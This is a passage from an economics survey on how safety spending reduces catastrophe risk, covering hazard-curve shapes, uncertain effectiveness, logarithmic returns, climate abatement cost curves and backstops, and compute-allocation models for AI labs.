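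The table gives the safety spending needed for different chances of disaster, as a multiple of the amount that leaves a 50 percent chance.

| Chance of disaster | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 99 | 9.9 |

Nobody knows which column best describes catastrophic risk. Jensen and colleagues base the power law on evidence that scores on some AI safety benchmarks follow one as computing power increases, and they note that far less research exists on how safety scales than on how performance does. Even if a benchmark follows a power law, the odds of avoiding a disaster may not follow the same one.

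Performance rarely stays fixed in a race. If a developer increases its total computing power and keeps the same split, s scales as that total raised to the power α − θβ, where β describes how performance scales with computing power. The curve is S-shaped in total spending only if α − θβ is above 1. If α − θβ is negative, a bigger budget makes disaster more likely.

Competition can create an S shape even when each developer has diminishing returns. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance that all of them are safe is the product of their individual chances. If n identical developers raise their safety spending together, returns rise at first whenever nα is above 1. With three developers and α = 0.5, returns rise until the overall chance of safety reaches 1.6 percent and then fall, so the increasing returns would matter only when disaster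 is almost certain.

Most other recent race models do not have S-shaped returns to safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a logistic curve determines who wins the race, but the chance of a safe outcome equals the winner's chosen level of safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes an extension in which the chance of failure is e^(−λτ), where τ is time and the learning rate λ rises with safety investment at a diminishing rate. That curve is log-convex in investment, so the 37 percent rule applies.

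*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has the result closest to Hausken's. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and both face a hazard whenever the more advanced system exceeds a safety threshold. The hazard is concave in the gap between that system and the threshold, so narrowing a large gap by one unit removes no more hazard than narrowing a small one by one unit, and may remove less. When the companies are equally advanced, both pause if they are only slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it.

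## Unknown effectiveness and logarithmic returns

The models discussed so far assume that the planner knows how effective safety spending is, although the modelers themselves are guessing. A planner who is also guessing faces a different hazard curve. Suppose spending x leaves a share e^(−ax) of a one-time risk, and the planner has only a rough idea of a. Because welfare falls in proportion to the probability of catastrophe, the planner can replace the unknown curve with the average of e^(−ax) over the possible values of a.

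This average can have a different shape from every curve that goes into it. If a is equally likely to be zero or α, the average falls exponentially at first and then levels off at half of the risk, which is Jones's curve with φ = 0.5. His floor can therefore represent either a risk half of which cannot be removed or an even chance that safety spending does nothing.

### From exponentials to a power law

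A planner who thinks a could be any positive number might describe it with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to a^(k−1)e^(−ka/ā). Here ā is the mean, and k sets the spread: the standard deviation is ā/√k, so a smaller k means more uncertainty. The average share of the risk that remains is

∫a^(k−1)e^(−(k/ā+x)a) da / ∫a^(k−1)e^(−(k/ā)a) da.

Both integrals have the form ∫a^(k−1)e^(−ba) da, which equals a constant divided by b^k. The constant cancels, leaving

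[(k/ā)/(k/ā + x)]^k = (1 + āx/k)^(−k).

An average of exponentials is therefore a power law, shifted so that the risk stays finite at zero spending. Gordon and Loeb's first family of breach curves has the same formula. The table gives the percentage of the risk that remains.

| Spending (āx) | Known rate | k = 4 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 16.7 | 30.2 |
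| 20 | below 0.01 | 0.08 | 4.8 | 15.6 |

At āx = 5, a planner who knows the rate expects 0.7 percent of the risk to remain, while a planner with k = 1 expects 17 percent. Most of the difference comes from cases in which spending does little to reduce the risk. With k = 1, there is an 18 percent chance that a is less than a fifth of its mean, and those cases account for 70 percent of the expected remaining risk.

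The economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics to combine interest rates. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he surveyed 2,160 economists about the right rate for discounting future benefits. Even if each of them believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes the combined rate decline over time. Weitzman explains in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009) that the weight on high rates shrinks until only the lowest rates matter. Similarly, a large safety budget deals with the risk in every case where spending works well, so further dollars help only where it works badly.

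The elasticity of the average curve rises toward k as spending grows. An elasticity of 0.3, the value used in Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation, could therefore come from averaging exponential curves if the planner's standard deviation for a were about 1.8 times the mean.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across all the problems falls roughly as a power law, because a few are so hard that they remain unsolved after many attempts. For example, if the chance of success per attempt were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, nine attempts would leave 10 percent of them unsolved, compared with 0.2 percent if every problem had a chance of one-half.

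Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the exponent depends only on how common the very hard problems are. For the planner, the curve at large budgets therefore depends on the probability of very small values of a. If a cannot be below some positive minimum, the average eventually declines exponentially at that minimum rate. But researchers can measure success rates on mathematics problems, whereas the distribution of a for AI safety only describes someone's beliefs.

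### Averaging budgets and averaging curves

Uncertainty about a does not change the return on the first dollar, which depends only on the mean. Its effect on the best budget depends on the size of the danger. Let E again be the expected loss without safety spending, and value every dollar of consumption equally. If the planner knows that a equals ā, the best budget is ln(āE)/ā. With k = 1, the planner minimizes x + E/(1 + āx), and the best budget is

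x = (√(āE) − 1)/ā.

With ā = 1 per percent of GDP and an expected loss of 4 percent of GDP, uncertainty lowers the best budget from 1.4 to 1 percent. With an expected loss of 100 percent of GDP, it raises the budget from 4.6 to 9 percent. Uncertainty leaves the best budget unchanged when the expected loss is about 12 percent of GDP.

Averaging the best budget for each of many parameter draws, as Jones does in his simulations, can give a result that is too high or too low. In the table below, the expected loss is 10 percent of GDP, and a has two equally likely values. Budgets are percentages of GDP, and a is measured per percent of GDP.

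| Possible values of a | Best budget if a is low | Best budget if a is high | Average of the two | Best budget if a is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 or 2 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 2.48 | 1.76 |

When a is either 0.05 or 2, the average of the budgets that would be best for each value is too low. A planner who knew that a was 0.05 would spend nothing, which pulls the average down. But a planner who doesn't know a should still spend 1.28 percent of GDP, because a wasted dollar costs only a dollar, while the first dollar avoids $20 of loss if a is 2. When a is either 0.2 or 2, the average is too high. At that average, 2.48 percent of GDP, another dollar avoids $1.22 of loss if a is 0.2 but only $0.14 if a is 2, which on average is less than the dollar spent.

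Climate economists have debated the same practice. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) point out in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* that the policymaker in each run faces no uncertainty, so averaging the runs describes a world in which people learn the true parameters before choosing a policy. They still consider the practice useful for testing how sensitive a model is to its assumptions. Crost and Traeger (2013) tested it in *Optimal climate policy* on DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, and found that it can get even the direction of uncertainty's effect wrong.

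The difference also affects Jones's simulations. He draws ξ, the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, uniformly between 0 and 0.99. Because α = −T ln(1 − ξ), α almost exactly follows a gamma distribution with k = 1. For a planner with those beliefs, the average curve for the removable risk is close to 1/(1 + Tx). By a rough calculation with the other parameters at their baseline values, the best budget on this curve is about 12 percent of GDP in Jones's original units, compared with 11 percent if one finds the best budget for each draw and averages them. With the units matched, the best budget on the average curve is zero, but the average of the best budgets is about 0.2 percent, because some draws make safety spending effective enough to be worthwhile.

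### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Around 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related argument about problems that may take almost any amount of work to solve. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, and that spending achieves nothing until it reaches D, when the problem is solved. If people knew D, the chance of solving the problem would jump from zero to one at that level of spending. When D is uncertain, the chance rises gradually as spending increases.

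The argument applies when people do not know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing D. The distribution is then wide and fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, so he approximates it as flat between a lowest plausible difficulty L and a highest one U. The chance of having solved the problem after spending x is

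ln(x/L)/ln(U/L).

Each doubling of spending adds the same amount to this chance, ln 2/ln(U/L). If the difficulty lies between L = $1 billion and U = $10 trillion, a doubling adds 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes the total from $2 billion to $4 billion or from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. The marginal return at total spending x is 1/(x ln(U/L)), so an extra dollar adds a tenth as much to the chance when total spending is ten times as high.

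A planner who has spent x without success can rule out every difficulty below x. The chance that the next dollar solves the problem is then slightly higher, at 1/(x ln(U/x)). Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which follows from assuming no knowledge of scale. The chance is then proportional to 1/x, so returns again diminish.

Exponential curves with an unknown rate can produce the same pattern. Suppose a, instead of D, is equally likely to have any order of magnitude within a wide range. A budget of x then removes nearly all the risk if a is far above 1/x and almost none if a is far below it. As long as 1/x stays within the range, each doubling of the budget halves this threshold and lowers expected risk by about the same amount.

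### The budget that logarithmic returns imply

Suppose that solving the problem would remove the whole risk. Between L and U, the planner minimizes x + E ln(U/x)/ln(U/L), and the best budget is

x = E/ln(U/L).

With logarithmic returns, the budget is a fixed share of the expected loss, so doubling the expected loss doubles the budget. On an exponential curve, doubling the expected loss only adds a fixed amount to the budget, ln 2/a. If the problem's difficulty ranges from $1 billion to $10 trillion, the budget is 11 percent of the expected loss. An expected loss of $1 trillion justifies total spending of $109 billion, which has a 51 percent chance of solving the problem.

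Because spending less than L achieves nothing, the best budget also jumps under this curve. Spending is worthwhile only if the formula gives at least e times L, or about $2.7 billion in the example. The best budget is zero until the expected loss reaches $25 billion, when it jumps to about $2.7 billion.

Cotton-Barratt's own budget depends on timing. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year and doing the research then. Let τ/x be the chance that the extra dollar solves the problem, where x is total spending to date. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and i is the interest rate, spending now gains τB/x and waiting gains i. The best total is

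x = τB/i.

He gives the example of τ = 1/15, which roughly matches a belief that the problem has at least an even chance of being solved before total research grows a thousandfold. At a 3 percent interest rate, total spending to date should be about twice the yearly benefit. If the benefit grows at the interest rate and funding grows smoothly, annual spending should be about τB.

For a continuing hazard, solving the problem a year earlier avoids a year of danger. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a value of life of 180 years of consumption, B is 18 percent of annual consumption. With τ = 1/15, the formula gives annual safety spending of about 1.2 percent of consumption. But if the danger occurs only once, at a fixed date, a solution that arrives after that date is worth nothing, and the formula doesn't apply.

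### From one problem to a whole field

For a single problem, the expected returns are logarithmic, but the actual benefit arrives all at once when the problem is solved. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many separate problems, the actual returns should also be roughly logarithmic. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about the same number of problems and the same total benefit, but solving them all costs ten times as much as in the range below.

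This does not require researchers to know which problems are easiest. In one of his examples, researchers work on 200 problems in parallel, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total spending doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the 2 that a logarithmic curve predicts. With only 100 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.4, because researchers start to run out of problems.

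In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) supports the idea with data on drug approvals, historical research progress and other fields. None of these data show how catastrophe risk responds to spending. If an attacker needs only one opening, as in the earlier security example, solving half the problems may barely reduce the risk.

### Very low and very high spending

A logarithmic curve cannot hold at every level of spending. The marginal return, 1/x, would grow without bound as spending x approached zero, and at a large enough budget the chance of success would exceed 100 percent.

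At the low end, a project may include a large predictable cost. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task with an unknown part plus routine work that costs 1,000 units. The task cannot be completed for less than 1,000, and many of the plausible total costs may be clustered just above that. A commenter on a later forum post gave the example of COVID vaccines. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have made much difference, since neither sum would pay for delivering vaccines to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have.

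At high levels of spending, there may be a slow but reliable method with a known cost. The chance of success then rises sharply when spending reaches that cost, and further spending adds nothing. Returns may also run out gradually. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which the promise of different lines of inquiry varies by many orders of magnitude, so total progress looks logarithmic over a wide range of effort but eventually approaches a limit.

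The problem may also be impossible to solve. To account for this, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of the work by p, the probability that a solution exists. The hazard curve then has a floor of 1 − p. Failure is evidence that no solution exists, so p should fall as unsuccessful spending accumulates. If p starts at one-half and spending has covered half of the plausible range on the logarithmic scale without success, p should fall to one-third.

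### Comparing one risk with another

The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours have used an informal model that compares causes by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt's formula for marginal benefit, τB/x, defines these terms mathematically, with B as the scale, 1/x as the neglectedness and τ as the tractability. In the simple model, τ is the probability of success by the time spending reaches some higher level, divided by the logarithm of how many times larger that level is. Even a large error in judging the remaining difficulty therefore has a modest effect on τ. For example, τ is 0.11 if there is a 50% chance of a solution by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, and 0.05 if reaching the same chance would take a ten-thousandfold increase.

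When other people's funding for a field keeps growing, Cotton-Barratt replaces total spending with annual spending. Using this approach, he estimates that an extra dollar for nuclear fusion is worth about $22, assuming annual funding of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1 trillion and a 50 percent chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold.

A 2022 forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, applies the same logic to choosing among causes. Its baseline is a problem with a 10 percent chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost certain to be solved by one doubling, while one ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 percent chance. The post argues that most problems people seriously consider lie between these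 extremes, but that their scale can differ much more. It contrasts an estimate of 0.1 percent for existential risk from nuclear war over the next century with estimates of around 30 percent for AI. On this view, someone would need a specific reason to think the larger risk is a hundred times less tractable.

Commenters offered several such reasons. One called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", which people should abandon once they know how a problem is structured. Another argued that a field with almost no funding may be neglected because it is intractable. The commenter's example was adapting to extreme heat, where they could find no organizations to fund. A third argued that years of work without much progress are evidence that a problem is hard.

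Priorities can also change as spending grows. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with foods that do not depend on sunlight, which could feed people after a nuclear war. It evaluates the 100 millionth dollar spent on such foods, since early dollars may achieve more than later ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, a project by Cotton-Barratt was designed to prioritize types of AI safety work, using a model that includes diminishing returns and uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive.

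How much a larger AI safety budget would reduce risk depends heavily on the return per doubling. Ord estimated that spending specifically on existential risk was $100 million a year in 2020. Raising that to the $100 billion that Jones discusses would take about ten doublings. These would remove essentially all of the risk if each removed 10 percentage points, but only about a tenth of it if each removed 1 point. In either case, the first extra $100 million would achieve as much as the last $50 billion.

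## Climate policy: abatement cost curves and backstop technologies

Since around 1990, climate economists have been estimating, and revising their estimates of, how much a given amount of spending cuts greenhouse gas emissions. They call these cuts *abatement*. Their task is similar to modeling how safety spending reduces AI risk, but easier, because they can count the tons of carbon dioxide (CO2) that a measure avoids and look up the market prices of many measures.

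### The cost curve in DICE

William Nordhaus began developing DICE, the climate and economy model mentioned above, in 1989. Its abatement cost function is

Λ = θ1 μ^θ2,

where μ is the fraction of emissions that society cuts and Λ is the cost as a share of world output. In the 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set θ2 at 2.6 and θ1 at 0.109 for the year 2020. Cutting all emissions in 2020 would therefore have cost about 11 percent of output.

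θ1 comes from the price of a *backstop technology*, which can remove the whole remaining problem at a known, high unit price. In DICE, the backstop is a set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. These could be solar, wind or safe nuclear power, or something not yet invented.

Let p be the backstop price per ton and σ the tons emitted per dollar of output without any controls. Raising μ by a small amount dμ avoids σdμ tons per dollar of output and costs θ1θ2μ^(θ2−1)dμ. Dividing the cost by the tons gives the price of the last ton avoided:

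θ1 θ2 μ^(θ2−1) / σ.

When society cuts all emissions, μ is 1 and this price must equal p. Therefore

θ1 = pσ/θ2.

The published version of *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024) sets the backstop price at $515 per ton in 2050, in 2019 dollars, which is the median from a set of much more detailed energy models. Barrage and Nordhaus assume the price falls by 1 percent a year until 2050, which implies about $695 in 2020, and by 0.1 percent a year after that. Emissions per dollar of output also decline, so the cost of eliminating emissions falls to 2.7 percent of output by 2100.

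The exponent has a weaker basis. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the cost function as "estimated to be highly convex", while *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls DICE's value of 2.6 an assumption. RICE, the regional version of DICE, uses 2.8, according to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025). The exponent matters most for partial emissions cuts. If it were 2 and the backstop price stayed the same, halving emissions would cost about twice as much as it does in DICE. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) therefore treats the exponent, the initial backstop price and its rate of decline as uncertain and draws each from a range.

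### From spending to reduction

The DICE equation gives spending as a function of the reduction. Solving it for μ puts it in the same form as the hazard curves:

μ = (Λ/θ1)^(1/2.6), for spending up to θ1.

The fraction of emissions that remains is 1 − μ. The table uses the 2050 backstop price.

| Spending (% of the cost of a full cut) | Emissions cut (%) | Price of the last ton avoided |
|---|---|---|
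| 0.1 | 7 | $7 |
| 1 | 17 | $30 |
| 10 | 41 | $125 |
| 16.5 | 50 | $170 |
| 50 | 77 | $336 |
| 100 | 100 | $515 |

The first half of the cut costs about 16 percent of the full amount, while the last tenth costs 24 percent. The first ton costs almost nothing, so the return on the first dollar is unlimited, as it is under Aschenbrenner's 2019 power law. But society has already spent the first dollars. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policy cuts emissions by about 5 percent, at a carbon price of about $6 a ton.

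At the other end, unlike on an exponential curve or a power law in spending, the problem disappears at a finite cost. On the DICE curve, the last dollar of a full cut still avoids a ton for every $515 spent, and then there is nothing left to cut. (Some versions let μ rise to 1.2, because society can also remove carbon from the air.)

The best budget can therefore be a corner solution at the top of the range. Suppose every ton avoided is worth the same amount. If that amount is above the backstop price, the planner eliminates all emissions, and greater danger does not change the budget. If it is below the backstop price, the best budget is μ/2.6 of the value of eliminating all emissions, where μ is the share of emissions cut. The best budget never exceeds 1/2.6, or 38 percent, of that value, which is just above Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37 percent.

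### Curves built measure by measure

Engineers build abatement curves from the bottom up. For each measure, such as insulating homes or building wind farms, they estimate the cost per ton of emissions avoided and the number of tons the measure could avoid. They then draw each measure as a block, with the cost as its height and the tons as its width, and line up the blocks from cheapest to most expensive. *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (Taylor, 2012) traces the method to energy-saving curves from the early 1980s. The best-known example is a global curve that the consulting firm McKinsey published in 2009.

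If society can carry out the measures in order from cheapest to most expensive, diminishing returns are guaranteed, as in Lelarge's account of security spending.

The engineering curves can also be used to check DICE. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023), in *The Costs of 'Costless' Climate Mitigation*, compared DICE and two similar economic models with Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that cover 43 activities and draw on 175 sources. In the IPCC estimates, measures costing up to $50 a ton could cut global emissions by 43 percent in 2030, compared with an average of 26 percent in the economic models.

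Nearly all of the gap comes from measures with *negative costs*, which save more money than they cost. These measures account for 16 percentage points of the IPCC's cut and none of the cut in the economic models, which assume that people have already taken every profitable opportunity. Without them, the two approaches differ by less than 2 percentage points at prices between $20 and $50.

Economists have long doubted that so many profitable measures go unused. Brad DeLong, quoted in Brookings' *More on negative costs of reducing greenhouse gases*, replied that businesses regularly pay McKinsey to find this kind of saving. Experimental evidence supports the skeptics in at least one important case, weatherization (insulating and sealing homes), which engineering studies often estimate to have a negative cost. *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Gillingham and Stock, 2018) reports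 that a randomized trial by Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram implied a cost of about $350 a ton. The three researchers attributed the difference mainly to flaws in the engineering models.

Negative costs also distort the ranking. Taylor gives the example of insulating two identical houses, one heated by gas and the other by electricity, when both fuels cost the same. The owners save the same amount of money, but insulating the electric house avoids more than twice as much carbon. The standard method still ranks the gas house first, at −£297 a ton compared with −£124 for the electric one, because dividing the same savings by fewer tons gives a more negative cost. Taylor proves that no single score can rank measures with negative costs in a reasonable way.

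Interactions between measures are another problem. An electric car charged with coal power avoids little carbon. Gillingham and Stock calculate that an electric Ford Focus in a coal-powered region has about the same carbon footprint as a large Ford Explorer. The same car avoids much more carbon when the electricity is clean, so the two measures together save more than the sum of their separate effects. Other measures overlap. Insulation avoids less carbon in a house that already has clean heating, so adding the two separate estimates counts some tons twice. Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, list interactions and double counting among the curves' faults, along with the omission of non-financial costs and a limited treatment of uncertainty.

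### When cheapest first is the wrong order

The curves also leave out how long each measure takes. The National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) warned that a McKinsey-type curve makes its options falsely appear free of constraints on deployment. The DICE equation has a similar weakness, since the cost of cutting emissions by 80 percent this year does not depend on how much society cut last year.

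*Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) shows why this matters, using a model with two measures and yearly emissions of 5 billion tons. The numbers are illustrative.

| | "Cheap" | "Deep" |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per ton | $30 | $60 |
| Yearly emissions it can avoid (billion tons) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Years to put fully in place | 25 | 70 |

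The planner wants to keep total emissions from 2000 to 2050 within a limit at the lowest cost, with a discount rate of 5 percent. If the limit is 175 billion tons, the planner starts the expensive measure in 2023, four years before the cheap one reaches its full potential. If the limit is about 130 billion tons, both have to start in 2000. Even with a loose limit of 210 billion tons, which the cheap measure could meet alone, the planner uses the expensive one from 2040 so that the cheap one can wait until 2011.

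If the target instead applies to emissions in a particular year, the best plan can start with the expensive measure. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte give the example of the European Union's goals of cutting emissions by 20 percent by 2020 and 75 percent by 2050. The cheapest way to meet the first goal might leave too little time for the slow measures that the second requires. In a later paper, *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) find that a long-term strategy should begin with significant investment in abatement.

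A spending curve for a single year can therefore lead to the wrong purchases, even if every cost on it is correct.

### Cost forecasts and actual prices

The most visible errors in climate cost estimates concern solar power and batteries. Gillingham and Stock report that solar panel prices fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2015, and that electric car battery prices fell by 75 percent between 2009 and 2015. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy models had overestimated the cost of renewable technologies and underestimated how quickly people would adopt them. A study described in pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reached a similar conclusion about past projections for solar power and energy storage.

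Simple extrapolation did better. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) forecast that solar module prices would probably keep falling by about 10 percent a year. It also mentioned an earlier survey in which experts judged how likely modules were to cost less than 30 cents a watt by 2030. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that a typical module cost about 26 cents a watt by 2023 and that module costs have fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990.

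Wind power costs have trended downward for decades, but extrapolating the total can hide a floor that is visible only when the components are examined separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not declined. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both kinds of cost have fallen, and they forecast about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

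The backstop price depends on the last and hardest emissions to eliminate, so it can stay high even when solar panels are cheap. A power grid that relies heavily on solar also needs storage for when the sun isn't shining. If the easy cuts become cheaper while the last ones stay expensive, the cost curve becomes more convex, and lowering θ1 alone would not capture the change. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their backstop price is controversial and higher than some estimates of the cost of renewable energy or carbon capture. In DICE, reaching zero emissions costs several percent of output for decades, while Way and colleagues conclude that a rapid transition to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

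*Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus 2018) updates the 1992 version of DICE one piece at a time until it matches the latest version. The estimated damage from emitting a ton of CO2 in 2015 rises from about $5 to $31. Replacing the abatement function changes that estimate by zero percent. But this is weak evidence that the old cost assumptions were right, because Nordhaus calculates the damage along the actual path of emissions, which includes little abatement.

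### Spending that lowers later costs

In DICE, the backstop price falls on a fixed schedule, whatever society spends. Another view is that spending drives the decline, because manufacturers learn as they produce more. Economists call this *learning by doing*. If this view is right, a dollar of abatement today avoids some emissions and also makes later abatement cheaper.

Two rules describe how technologies get cheaper. Under Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, they fall as a power of cumulative production, the total amount produced so far. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 22 percent, the cost falls by about 12 percent a year, which is the same exponential decline that Moore's law can describe. Baumgärtner and Farmer write that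 the choice between the two rules remains open.

The policy advice depends on what makes costs fall. Society can save money by waiting if costs fall with time alone, but waiting stops the decline if they fall with production.

Solar power offers some evidence for learning. Gillingham and Stock point out that panel sales began to grow around 2002 and then rose quickly with generous subsidies in Germany and California, and that prices fell most steeply after about 2007. The early subsidies were very expensive if judged only by the emissions they avoided directly. One study put the cost of German and Spanish solar subsidies at roughly $570 to $1,500 a ton. But the subsidies also helped make panels cheaper for other countries that bought them later. Todd Gerarden estimated that the innovation encouraged by subsidies raised their long-run benefits by at least 22 percent.

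Other technologies did not follow this pattern. Nuclear power received large research subsidies for decades, yet its construction costs rose. Gillingham and Stock also expect little change in the cost of sealing leaks in gas pipes, since workers already know how to dig up streets and replace pipes.

A modeler who includes learning also has to decide how it lowers the curve. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) considers two possibilities for a curve with the DICE shape and a maximum price of $550 a ton. Learning can reduce every price by the same percentage, which leaves the shape unchanged, or by the same dollar amount. Taking $50 a ton off every price would make the first 22 percent of the emissions cut free. A 9 percent reduction would also take about $50 off the highest price, but it would make none of the cut free.

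### What carries over to AI safety

Epoch AI describes *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI, as an "integrated assessment model", the term climate economists use for models like DICE. GATE combines models of AI development, automation and economic growth, but it has no curve linking safety spending to risk.

A modeler who wanted to add such a curve would have no unit equivalent to the ton of emissions. In climate models, spending reduces emissions, lower emissions reduce warming, and less warming reduces damage. Abatement costs concern only the first of these steps, which people can measure. Barrage and Nordhaus call the last step, from warming to damage, "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics", and their 2023 estimate of damage is almost twice the one from 2016. A hazard curve for AI has to go from spending to harm in a single step, and researchers have rough figures only for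 the spending. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

An engineering cost curve for AI safety would also require the effects of different safeguards to add up. A ton of emissions avoided by a wind farm helps the climate as much as a ton avoided by insulation. The value of an AI safeguard depends much more on which other safeguards are in place, as in the earlier examples of unclosed openings and shared failures. Interactions between measures complicate climate curves too, but for AI they could determine the entire ranking of safeguards. Analysts could still estimate what each safeguard costs, but its effect on risk would remain a matter of judgment.

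AI safety has no known backstop technology. Clean energy can replace fossil fuels because it provides the same service without the emissions. An equivalent for AI would provide the same abilities without the danger of catastrophe, at a known price. Halting AI development could remove much of the danger, but society would also lose the benefits, and enforcing a halt has no market price.

*The Economics of p(doom)* considers a transition to advanced AI in which society buys complete safety by giving up a fraction of its consumption every year, forever. The largest fraction worth giving up measures the value of a backstop to society, but does not show what a backstop would cost or whether one could exist.

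The backstop price matters for the shape of the cost curve because DICE uses it to set the cost at every level of abatement. Applying the same formula to AI would mean assuming that some safety spending is always worthwhile and that a large enough finite budget would reduce the risk to zero.

The lessons about timing require fewer measurements. If some safety research takes twenty years and advanced AI arrives in ten, starting that research after the cheaper work is finished is too late, whatever the exact hazard curve. It is harder to predict whether early spending would also make later safety work cheaper. Costs might fall as researchers build tools that others can reuse, as they did for solar panels, or they might not, as with nuclear power. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a given amount of safety work achieves less as AI systems become more capable, which counteracts any gains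 from learning.

Climate economists can also discover their mistakes sooner. Solar panel prices are available every year, so a bad forecast becomes obvious within a decade. A decade without an AI catastrophe would provide much less evidence. The probability of such a decade is 99 percent if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and 90 percent if it is 1 percent a year. Someone who considered the two hazards equally likely beforehand would afterward put the chance of the lower one at only 52 percent.

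## Compute-allocation models of 2026

A company that builds advanced AI must divide its main input, computing power (compute), among safety research, paying customers and *capability research*, which makes models more powerful. In papers from October and November 2026, the economist Li Gan treats this division as the budget problem, so the input to the hazard curve is a share of compute instead of a share of GDP.

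In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give up compute for safety, and when. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on the limits of regulation, Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to cap both risk and delay. Both papers use the same scenario, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This *takeoff period* lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. In the scenario, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

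### State hazard and step hazard

Let F be the capability of the lab's best model, running from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month. The second is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards by the same proportion. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at a given capability and pace.

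If a lab takes twice as long to make the same gain in capability and learns nothing about safety, it accumulates twice the state hazard and the same step hazard. Slowing down therefore lowers risk only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time. Gan adds the two hazards, so danger continues when development stops, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's extended equation multiplies the level of technology by the speed at which it advances, which makes the hazard zero at that point.

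### From the safety share to the hazard

Safety knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)],

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share doubles it.

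After 12 months at a constant share, S is 0.517 + 2.31√s. Putting this into the hazard equation shows that a year of research multiplies the hazard at any given capability and pace by

e^(−S) = 0.60 × e^(−2.31√s).

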